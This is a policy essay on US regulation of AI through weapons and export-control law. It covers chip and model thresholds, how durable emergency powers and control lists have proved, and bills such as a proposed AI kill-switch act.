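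Klyman and Piliero overstate how sharp the line is between civilian and military nuclear work. Most nuclear power plants need enriched uranium, and a country can use the same kind of centrifuge to make fuel or bomb material. Reprocessing spent fuel can also serve either purpose, and France does it for its power stations. Nuclear controls work partly because inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, so negotiators can write a limit into an agreement. AI has no equally good measure, which is why so much of the debate over controlling it is about thresholds.

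Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that critics miss much of the analogy's value, because researchers often use it to learn what will not work. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. According to one work in her review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable. Another work cites Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project as a warning against relying on secrecy.

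Both examples are reasons to doubt that chip controls will quickly lead to an international agreement. China is likely to see controls that preserve an American lead much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan. Hatz is right that the analogy helps researchers think about the problem, but it does not show that AI needs nuclear-style licensing. The closest nuclear parallel to a dangerous model may be Restricted Data, since both are information that people can copy. Nuclear secrecy has worked much less well than control of nuclear material.

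### Whether the benefits exceed the cost

The fourth premise depends mainly on a very small probability. Suppose a deliberate pandemic would cost $10 trillion and a control would reduce the annual chance of one by 1 in 10,000. The control would then prevent an average of $1 billion in harm a year, and the government should adopt it if it costs less than that. If the true reduction is 1 in a million, the benefit falls to $10 million. Officials cannot determine from current evidence on uplift which figure is closer, and a larger estimate of the damage does not justify a control that would not have stopped the attacker.

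The harms of controls are also hard to estimate. They include lost sales, delayed products, and slower work on vaccines and other defenses, since legitimate biologists use the same models. Horowitz and Kahn point out that export controls encourage customers to find substitutes, so the benefit may shrink as the cost to American companies grows. When BIS relaxed its policy on H200 chips in January, it said the change would protect the security benefits of American leadership in AI. Officials who want to restrict China thus disagree about whether selling it fewer chips makes the United States safer.

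This premise is much easier to defend for a narrow control. Blocking answers about how to produce a listed pathogen leaves most users unaffected. Requiring a license for every powerful chip or model burdens everyone and prevents harm only in the few cases where someone would have built a weapon.

### Controlling chips or controlling uses

Horowitz and Kahn would govern AI mostly through the bodies that already oversee its various uses, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medicine. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that a general-purpose model is a poor target for regulation because the same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and help make hiring decisions. Those uses share few relevant features except technical ones, such as the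 model's size, so a rule covering all of them would be broad but shallow.

This reasoning is persuasive for most of the harms that Wang and colleagues discuss, because a regulator can, for example, examine a hiring tool and compensate people it treated unfairly. It is less persuasive for CBRN weapons. A ban on using AI to make a biological weapon adds little to section 175. A further penalty will not deter someone planning mass murder, and punishment after the use comes too late to prevent the harm.

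Wang and colleagues partly answer this by recommending that regulators look beyond the AI system to the whole "risk chain". For biological weapons, that would include synthesis screening, which takes place before anyone is hurt. Klyman and Piliero take a middle position. They accept that governments can limit who trains the most powerful models by controlling chips, but they expect little success in containing models that already exist. They favor agreements on state behavior and mandatory risk assessments before release.

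The choice depends partly on which threat the government wants to reduce. Chip controls make most sense against a rival state that wants to train its own frontier models. Screening and access controls are better suited to terrorists and lone attackers, who depend on models and materials that others supply. If the government cites the threat from lone attackers to justify controls on Chinese data centers, it needs to explain how those controls would reduce that threat.

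### Where to draw the line

A government that wants to control only dangerous systems needs a threshold that separates them from ordinary ones. It could base the threshold on computing power, measured capability, training data or end use.

A limit on training computation, such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations, is easy to apply and exempts nearly all small companies and university researchers. Wang and colleagues understand why regulators like such measures but call them poor proxies for harm. The limit would cover a very large model trained only on film and music, but miss most specialized biological models and any smaller model trained on a larger one's answers. Hyperdimensional adds that a fixed limit goes out of date as better software reduces the computation needed for the same ability.

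The November chip rule shows that a limit designed for frontier models can fit biology badly. About 750 H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The same chips would need only about six weeks to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, roughly the number used to train the protein model ESM3. A Chinese company could therefore rent just under the limit and train a model of ESM3's size without triggering the new data-center control. By contrast, the 2023 chip threshold of 4,800 was low enough to cover Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers.

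**Measured capability.** The most direct approach is to test whether a model helps people, and Executive Order 14110's definition depended partly on this. But choosing a test is difficult. Wang and colleagues explain that evaluators can check a hiring model against known outcomes, but a general-purpose model has no single task to check, and its benchmark scores may be a poor guide to its performance in real work. In the uplift studies, for example, a threshold based on computer tasks might have restricted models that gave novices no statistically significant help in the laboratory.

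A capability test can also miss dangers, because a model may perform poorly until someone retrains it or connects it to specialized tools. The order tried to address this by including models that people could "easily" modify, but officials would then have to predict what others will do. Testing also happens after the developer has paid for training, and the most realistic tests take months. Capability is still the best basis for deciding whether to restrict a particular model, provided that the government publishes which kinds of help matter and uses more than one type of test.

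The 2023 order set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This covered tools like ESM3, but it would also have covered models for designing vaccines and crops. Because of the word "mainly", a large general-purpose model could train on more biological data than a specialized one and still fall outside the category if most of its training data was ordinary text.

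A better rule might cover specific dangerous data instead of biology as a whole. Developers could then avoid stricter treatment by leaving those data out, and the filtering experiment suggests their models would lose little general ability. But regulators would need to inspect training data that companies keep secret. A list of the dangerous data could also help attackers, so the government would have to limit who saw it.

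Controls based on end use, such as the CBRN catch-alls, restrict the fewest harmless systems. A laptop, chatbot or chip cluster remains freely available until an exporter learns that it is going to a weapons program. These controls miss published weights and users whose purpose the supplier doesn't know, both of which are familiar gaps in export law.

A data center operator that rents hundreds of chips to one customer can reasonably check who that customer is, while a chatbot company cannot investigate everyone who asks about viruses. End-use controls therefore work best for large rentals, private transfers of model weights and specialized biological tools whose developers vet each user.

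These thresholds are more useful in sequence than as alternatives. Officials can use computing power and training data to choose which models to examine, including small biological ones. Capability tests can then show which of those models need stronger safeguards or limits on release, and customer checks can restrict the riskiest features to people with a legitimate reason to use them. This process would never cover an ordinary laptop, and it would cover a chip cluster only because of its size or customer. A general chatbot would face restrictions only on particular answers unless tests showed that its safeguards did not work. The pathogen-design model would get the closest attention, which it does not get under any current US rule.

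## Are these controls hard to remove?

One objection to using CBRN law on AI is that once officials place a model, its weights or its answers under that law, the restriction will stay in force after the reasons for it have weakened or disappeared. The long life of a control doesn't prove this by itself. The ban on possessing nerve agents, for example, has lasted for decades because the reasons for it have lasted too. The useful test cases are those where the danger shrank, or the controlled product became widely available, and the restriction remained.

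An agency can also withdraw an order and keep the legal power to issue another, as Commerce did 18 days after its June 2026 order against Anthropic.

### Statutes, secrets and emergencies

Most CBRN statutes, including the Atomic Energy Act, the biological and chemical weapons prohibitions and ECRA, stay in force until Congress changes them. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* lists permanent statutory authority for the EAR among the motives for ECRA. Repealing a law takes both houses and usually the President's signature, so a minority can preserve a statute that most legislators would no longer pass. This durability matters less for restrictions on AI models, because none of these statutes requires them and presidents and agencies have imposed the restrictions so far.

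Nuclear secrecy is the most durable part of CBRN law. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, ordinary classified records become public automatically after 25 years unless an agency claims an exemption. Restricted Data are outside that system, so a bomb design from 1945 stays secret until officials decide to release it. Officials do sometimes release nuclear secrets, as in December 1993, when Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed 204 previously unannounced nuclear tests, some of them about thirty years old. But in 1998, after agencies had released some nuclear information by mistake, Congress ordered a search for Restricted Data in records that were already public or about to be. If officials decided that a model's weights contained Restricted Data, the secrecy would have no end date, even if foreign models could later give the same answers.

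An emergency under IEEPA expires after a year unless the president renews it, but renewal is nearly automatic. President Clinton declared the weapons-proliferation emergency in Executive Order 12938 in November 1994. It was "extended in each subsequent year", according to President Obama's 2014 renewal, quoted in Visual Compliance's *Notice of November 7, 2014* (2014). President Biden renewed it in the Federal Register's *Notice of November 7, 2024* (2024), and President Trump did so a year later. The only justification in Trump's notice in the Federal Register (2025) is one sentence that repeats the 1994 finding of an "unusual and extraordinary threat" without new evidence.

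The 1994 emergency replaced an earlier one. Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* shows that President George H. W. Bush declared an emergency over chemical and biological weapons in November 1990. The catch-all controls grew out of the same effort that year. The Iran emergency is older and dates from 1979. Trump renewed it on November 3, 2026, partly because officials are still carrying out agreements from January 1981, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026). An emergency over North Korea's fissile material has lasted since 2008, according to The Korea Times' *US extends national emergency declaration over N. Korean threats for another year* (2026), and that threat has grown.

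Presidents can let an emergency lapse. One protecting Russian assets derived from uranium sales expired in June 2013, although a new emergency already covered the same property. Trump's 2025 renewal extended the emergency declared in Executive Order 12938 to November 14, 2026, with another renewal notice due by then. If a president missed such a deadline, the asset freezes on weapons proliferators would lose their legal basis. The catch-all controls would continue because ECRA now authorizes them separately.

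### Treaties and shared control lists

The United States has promised other countries that it will keep laws against these weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention both require members to prohibit the weapons at home, and neither has an end date. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires every country to outlaw work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other non-state groups, and to control exports of related materials. Any permanent member of the Council could veto the resolution's repeal.

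Congress would therefore break an international commitment if it repealed section 175 without a replacement. It could exempt a chatbot from export licensing without breaking such a commitment, because Resolution 1540 leaves countries considerable room to decide which controls are appropriate. But the resolution's definition of related materials includes technology on "national control lists" that someone could use to make the weapons. If BIS listed a biological design model, other governments might argue that the United States had accepted a duty to control it. BIS could weaken that argument by taking the model off the list.

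Several groups of countries coordinate their export lists by consensus, so one member can keep an outdated entry in place or block a new one. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 42-country group that covers dual-use goods, which has struggled to agree on additions since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In September 2024, BIS and a smaller set of like-minded countries instead introduced controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment.

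The United States could unilaterally remove its controls on AI chips and its 2025 entry for model weights, because they did not come from any of these groups. The Australia Group did agree to the control on gene-assembly software that BIS listed in 2021, so removing that one would mean persuading the other members or disregarding their agreement.

### Secret orders and lopsided blame

BIS does not publish its is-informed letters, so nobody outside the government can count how many are in force. The public learned of Nvidia's 2022 letter because the company told its investors. A company that receives a letter can sue, but it may prefer to negotiate, and competitors and researchers cannot challenge an order they don't know about. An unpublicized restriction on a small biological AI company could therefore last for years. Secrecy can also make a control easier to end, since officials who never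 published their reasons don't have to explain why those reasons no longer apply.

Officials also have more to fear from lifting a control than from keeping it. If someone uses a model in an attack after an official lifts a control on it, investigators will find out who lifted it. But if keeping the control delays a vaccine by two years, probably nobody will make the connection. Cautious officials will therefore keep some controls that do more harm than good.

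Recent disputes over chips show that officials face pressure both to tighten controls and to loosen them. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers criticized Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in November 2026 for not acting sooner against Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company that allegedly helped supply restricted chips to China. But the administration had loosened the rules on Nvidia's H200 chips in December 2025, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. Controls are likely to last longer when the losses fall on small laboratories, foreign students or people who would have used a product that was never built than when a control costs one company billions of dollars and that company lobbies against it.

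### Export rules that outlived their statute

The EAR are the best-known example of a control remaining in force after its expiry date. Before ECRA, they were based on the Export Administration Act of 1979, which Congress repeatedly failed to renew in time. In response, presidents declared emergencies under IEEPA and ordered the rules to continue. The Brennan Center lists six such declarations: in 1983, 1984 and 1990, twice in 1994, and in 2001.

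The Export Administration Act expired in August 1994. Congress revived it in November 2000, but only until August 20, 2001 (Congressional Research Service, *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization*, 2002). Exporters needed licenses throughout the 24 years before ECRA became law, though the Act was in force for only about nine months of that time.

Congress tried to replace the Act. A Senate committee adopted one bill in 1999, and a House committee approved another, with 35 amendments, in August 2001 (Fergusson, Shuey and Elwell, 2003, *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization*). Because the emergency kept the rules in force, legislators never had to settle their disagreement about how strict the rules should be. An expiry date may therefore not end a set of controls. But few people in Congress wanted to abolish export licensing, so the survival of these controls isn't evidence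 that they had outlived their purpose.

The 2001 emergency is closer to what the claim predicts. In August 2018, the stated reason for renewing it was that Congress had not renewed the 1979 Act, according to the text in Visual Compliance's *Notice of August 13, 2018* (2018). ECRA removed that reason when it became law that month, but the emergency continued for a different one. The notice quoted in Visual Compliance's *Notice of August 6, 2021* (2021) relies on three surviving sections of the 1979 Act. These impose sanctions for certain export violations and for missile, chemical and biological proliferation, which the government carries out under IEEPA. The Federal Register's *Notice of August 13, 2024* (2024) cites the same sections. The emergency remained in effect in August 2026, when Congress printed the U.S. House of Representatives' *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect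 to Export Control Regulations* (2026).

The new reason is genuine but much narrower than the old one. ECRA kept the existing regulations, orders and licenses in effect until officials changed them. Rules that presidents had sustained through emergency powers therefore gained a permanent statutory basis without anyone having to reconsider each one.

### Supercomputers, encryption and satellites

Supercomputer controls went out of date as computers got faster, as today's limits on AI chips do. From January 1996, civilian buyers in China, Russia and about 50 other countries needed a license to buy an American computer faster than 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). The limit for military buyers was 2,000 MTOPS.

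Congress made the limits harder to loosen after an American company sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998 required exporters to notify the government before sending certain countries any computer above 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second). A president who wanted to raise that figure had to tell Congress and wait 180 days. By 1999 Apple was advertising a desktop computer that it said the government classified as a weapon.

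Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush then raised the main limit five times between July 1999 and January 2002. It reached 190,000 MTOPS, about 27 times the civilian limit of 1996, and Congress shortened the waiting period to 60 days during that period. The control system stayed in place even as the limits changed. GAO found in December 2000 that the limits were ineffective because buyers could link smaller computers together, but BIS kept using MTOPS until 2006 and then adopted another measure. High-performance computers are still on the control list.

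Until the end of 1996, the State Department licensed most encryption exports as munitions. President Clinton transferred commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in Executive Order 13026 of November 15, 1996. He declared in the order that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, so a company couldn't defeat the control by showing that a foreign rival sold a similar product. He also declared that the facts about foreign availability were too sensitive for judicial review. Anthropic's main defense in June 2026 was that other models could do the same things, and a future president could respond to that defense in the same way.

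The US loosened its export restrictions on encryption anyway. Software companies were losing sales, more than 250 House members co-sponsored a bill to remove most of the controls, and courts had begun to treat source code as speech. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation used a machine that cost under $250,000 to break a message protected by a 56-bit key in less than three days, and most exported software had even shorter keys.

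In January 2000, just over three years after the transfer, Commerce let companies export encryption of any strength to most buyers after a government review. Programmers could post source code online if they told the government where it was. BIS didn't drop most of those notice requirements until March 2021. Strong encryption is still on the control list, and companies must file reports for some products, but the rules no longer prevent ordinary sales.

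Controls on satellites took much longer to remove. President Clinton had moved commercial communications satellites to the Commerce list in 1996. Investigators then accused two American companies of giving China technical help after Chinese rockets carrying their satellites failed. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1999, Congress put all satellites on the munitions list, effective March 15, 1999, and the president could not move them back. European manufacturers started selling satellites with no controlled American parts, which customers could launch on Chinese rockets.

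In April 2012 the Defense and State Departments reported that most communications satellites did not need munitions controls. Congress returned the decision to the president in January 2013, and most commercial satellites left the munitions list on November 10, 2014, more than 15 years after they were moved onto it. The transfer was part of President Obama's effort to rationalize the munitions and commercial lists. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2020) describes that effort as the focus of his export reforms. The 2013 law still bans satellite exports to China.

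The satellite case is the closest warning for AI because Congress may soon repeat it with chips. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push, after the November 2026 revelations about Nvidia and Megaspeed, to add chip restrictions to the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027. One proposal, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or renting time on them. As in 1998, a scandal about Chinese access has given legislators a reason to take a decision away from the executive branch. But a permanent ban on "the most advanced" chips could stay effective longer than a fixed speed limit if the law lets officials update the definition.

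### Three quick reversals

Three AI measures ended much faster. Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report on their most capable models, lasted just under 15 months. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*).

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and announced in May, just before the main compliance date, that it would not enforce it. The entry for model weights stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. During that time, exporters had to rely on BIS's statement that it would not enforce the rule, and another official could have withdrawn that statement. In the month that BIS removed the entry, it kept pursuing the Diffusion Rule's aim of controlling chips in third countries by issuing its rule on foreign data centers, which again requires licenses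 for most advanced chips going to countries such as Malaysia.

The June order against Anthropic was reversed the fastest, in 18 days. It affected paying customers immediately, and Anthropic could offer a new safeguard that let officials say the problem had changed.

These reversals are good evidence against a strong form of the claim, but their value is limited. A new administration ended two measures it had never supported, and officials ended the third after obtaining concessions. None shows what officials would do if they had publicly cited evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, when lifting the control would carry much more personal risk.

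Controls aimed at foreign rivals have also survived changes of president better than duties on American developers. Biden declared an emergency over sensitive technologies in countries of concern in August 2023, less than three months before he signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Trump revoked the AI order but renewed the emergency in the Federal Register's *Notice of August 3, 2026* (2026). The emergency Trump declared in 2019 over foreign technology in American supply chains stayed in force throughout Biden's presidency, and Trump continued it in the Federal Register's *Notice of May 11, 2026* (2026).

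### Who can undo each instrument

| Instrument | Who can undo it | By what act | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Commerce | Another letter | Anthropic order withdrawn after 18 days |
| Executive order | President | New order | Executive Order 14110 revoked after just under 15 months |
| Agency rule | BIS | New rule; BIS can stop enforcing sooner | Diffusion Rule abandoned after 4 months; weights entry removed 18 months later |
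| Performance limit | President and BIS, sometimes after notice to Congress | New figure | Supercomputer limit raised five times in under three years; control still exists |
| List placement by the executive | President and agencies | Order or rule | Encryption largely freed about three years after leaving the munitions list; entry still exists |
| List placement by Congress | Congress, then the agencies | New statute, then a rule | Most commercial satellites returned after more than 15 years |
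| Declared emergency | President or Congress | Termination, missed renewal or joint resolution | 1994 weapons emergency renewed every year through 2025 |
| Restricted Data status | Energy Department, jointly with the Defense Department for some weapons information | Declassification | No deadline; some data secret since the 1940s |
| Permanent statute | Congress | Repeal or amendment | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 still in force |

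Restrictions that one official can lift have lasted weeks or months when someone powerful objected, while those that Congress wrote into law have lasted much longer, even after the departments responsible for them recommended a change. Legal powers and nuclear secrecy are therefore mostly hard to remove, but particular restrictions on AI models mostly haven't been so far. Entries on control lists fall in between, because officials often keep an entry but loosen the control until it has little effect.

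Whether a control is deleted matters less to a developer than how much it burdens them. An American company selling an ordinary messaging app abroad today has little reason to care that encryption is still on the list. But while encryption stays listed, BIS can tighten the rules by changing an exception, which is easier than justifying a new control.

### What a withdrawn order leaves behind

The June order created almost no legal precedent. No court approved it, and a letter to one company does not bind BIS or anyone else. Since *Loper Bright*, judges look for consistency in an agency's interpretation, and one that appeared in a private letter and lasted 18 days is weak evidence of that. Several such letters over several years would be stronger evidence, so developers have a reason to contest the next one even if they expect Commerce to withdraw it.

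Hoefer worries that individual enforcement decisions set a practical precedent. He argues that they accumulate until they function like a rule, so a regulatory framework can exist before anyone has designed one. Events after June partly support his argument. Anthropic's promises to report malicious activity and coordinate future launches outlasted the order. The head of BIS told Congress that companies now know what the agency can do to them. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the June controls turned the administration's voluntary framework for reviewing models into an "emerging system of de facto licensing".

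Later measures can also reuse parts of revoked ones. Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The same number appeared in the Diffusion Rule and, in July 2026, in a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The DNA-synthesis framework that began with Biden's order now has a stricter successor under Trump. Parts of the 2026 order on frontier models may be reused in a similar way. The order disclaims any licensing power, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that it also creates a government benchmark for dangerous capability, which a mandatory system would need.

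This persistence isn't necessarily harmful. Officials reused the screening framework because DNA screening is a sensible safeguard. Reusing a number because it is familiar is more worrying, since 10<sup>26</sup> operations was always a poor measure of biological risk.

### Sunset clauses, reviews and published criteria

A sunset clause ends a law or rule on a set date unless someone renews it. Such clauses have had mixed results in this field. The 1979 export act had expiry dates, but emergency powers kept its controls in force. The Defense Production Act lapsed in the autumn of 2025, and Congress revived it within two months. The chemical facility program lapsed in 2023 and did not return, although the House had voted almost unanimously to keep it.

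The main difference was whether the president had another power to use. IEEPA covers foreign transactions, so it could sustain export licensing but not security inspections at American chemical plants. A sunset on export controls for AI models might accomplish little, because the president could use IEEPA to continue them except where its exemption for informational materials applies. A sunset on a domestic reporting duty would take effect, but an unrelated dispute in the Senate could then cause a useful safeguard to lapse.

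A better design would apply the deadline only to new uses of an existing power. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, which criticized Biden's AI order, proposes a "shot clock" for novel applications of the Defense Production Act, or a requirement that Congress act on them. Established military uses would continue as before. For export controls, this could mean that a first-of-its-kind order against a model expires after 90 days unless BIS replaces it with a published rule. Officials could still act overnight in an emergency, and they would have three months to justify the order publicly.

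Under the EAR, entries in 0Y521, the control list's holding category, already expire after one year unless BIS extends them. In January 2020, BIS used this category to control a narrow type of AI software that analyzes aerial and satellite images, and then extended the control at least twice. The deadline forced officials to decide each year whether to keep the control, but it didn't require them to show the public that the software was still worth controlling.

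Any fixed period is a guess about how fast AI will change. According to Mondaq, the House discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, with the block then expiring unless Congress renewed it. At a December 2026 panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year term, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A restriction on one named model should probably have a much shorter term than a general reporting duty.

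Periodic review works badly when skipping it has no consequences. The National Emergencies Act tells each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency, and Congress has mostly ignored that duty. A stronger review requirement would end the control unless officials published a finding that the model still gave substantially more help than models anyone could obtain. Officials could send classified evidence to the congressional committees. The same approach would help with Restricted Data, where Congress could require the Energy Department to reconsider within a year any decision to treat a model's weights as secret.

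Published criteria are the most useful remedy, because they let outsiders see when a control is out of date. In 1999, for example, it was clear that desktop computers were reaching the supercomputer limits. Outsiders could not make a comparable argument about the June order, because Commerce named two models without giving a standard they had failed. Hoefer observes that CAISI already evaluates frontier models, but no published standard determines which findings lead to which restrictions.

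Criteria can also be written to adjust automatically. The Diffusion Rule did not control closed weights less powerful than the best open model, so its threshold would have risen as open models improved. This principle is sensible for a broad measure of capability but less suitable for pathogen design, where an open model might match a closed one in general ability without having its specialized skills. For CBRN purposes, regulators would have to compare the kinds of weapons-related help the models give.

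### Would new AI laws replace the old powers?

Congress could reduce the government's reliance on weapons law by creating powers designed to regulate AI, but the bills pending in early December 2026 would mostly add to existing law.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for developers that train models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in those areas. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, released an outline on November 19 that would keep stricter state laws and displace only weaker ones. The other, Republican Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported in June that the bill's predecessor would also turn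 existing federal programs into law. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte hopes to pass AI legislation before January 3 that would establish CAISI by statute and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. A statutory basis would make government testing harder for a later president to abolish.

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would create a much stronger power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the Department of Homeland Security could respond to a serious incident by ordering a slowdown or shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train.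 If an operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. These thresholds would exclude nearly all specialized biological models. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing.

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before release, and the Remote Access Security Act would settle whether BIS can control access to models. None of these proposals is mainly meant to take powers away from Commerce or the Energy Department. If Congress passed only the Kill Switch Act, a developer could meet Homeland Security's requirements and still receive an export letter from BIS.

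A new law would replace the old powers only if Congress said so. Congress did something similar in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which makes its own procedures the exclusive means for certain kinds of surveillance. An AI statute could allow the government to restrict public access to a model only through the new process, with published criteria, a deadline and a way to challenge the restriction in court. Congress would probably want to exempt sanctions on named foreign buyers, Restricted Data and exports to known weapons programs from this rule, because existing law already fits them. Without such a rule, officials could choose whichever power had the fewest conditions, which would often be a private letter under the EAR.
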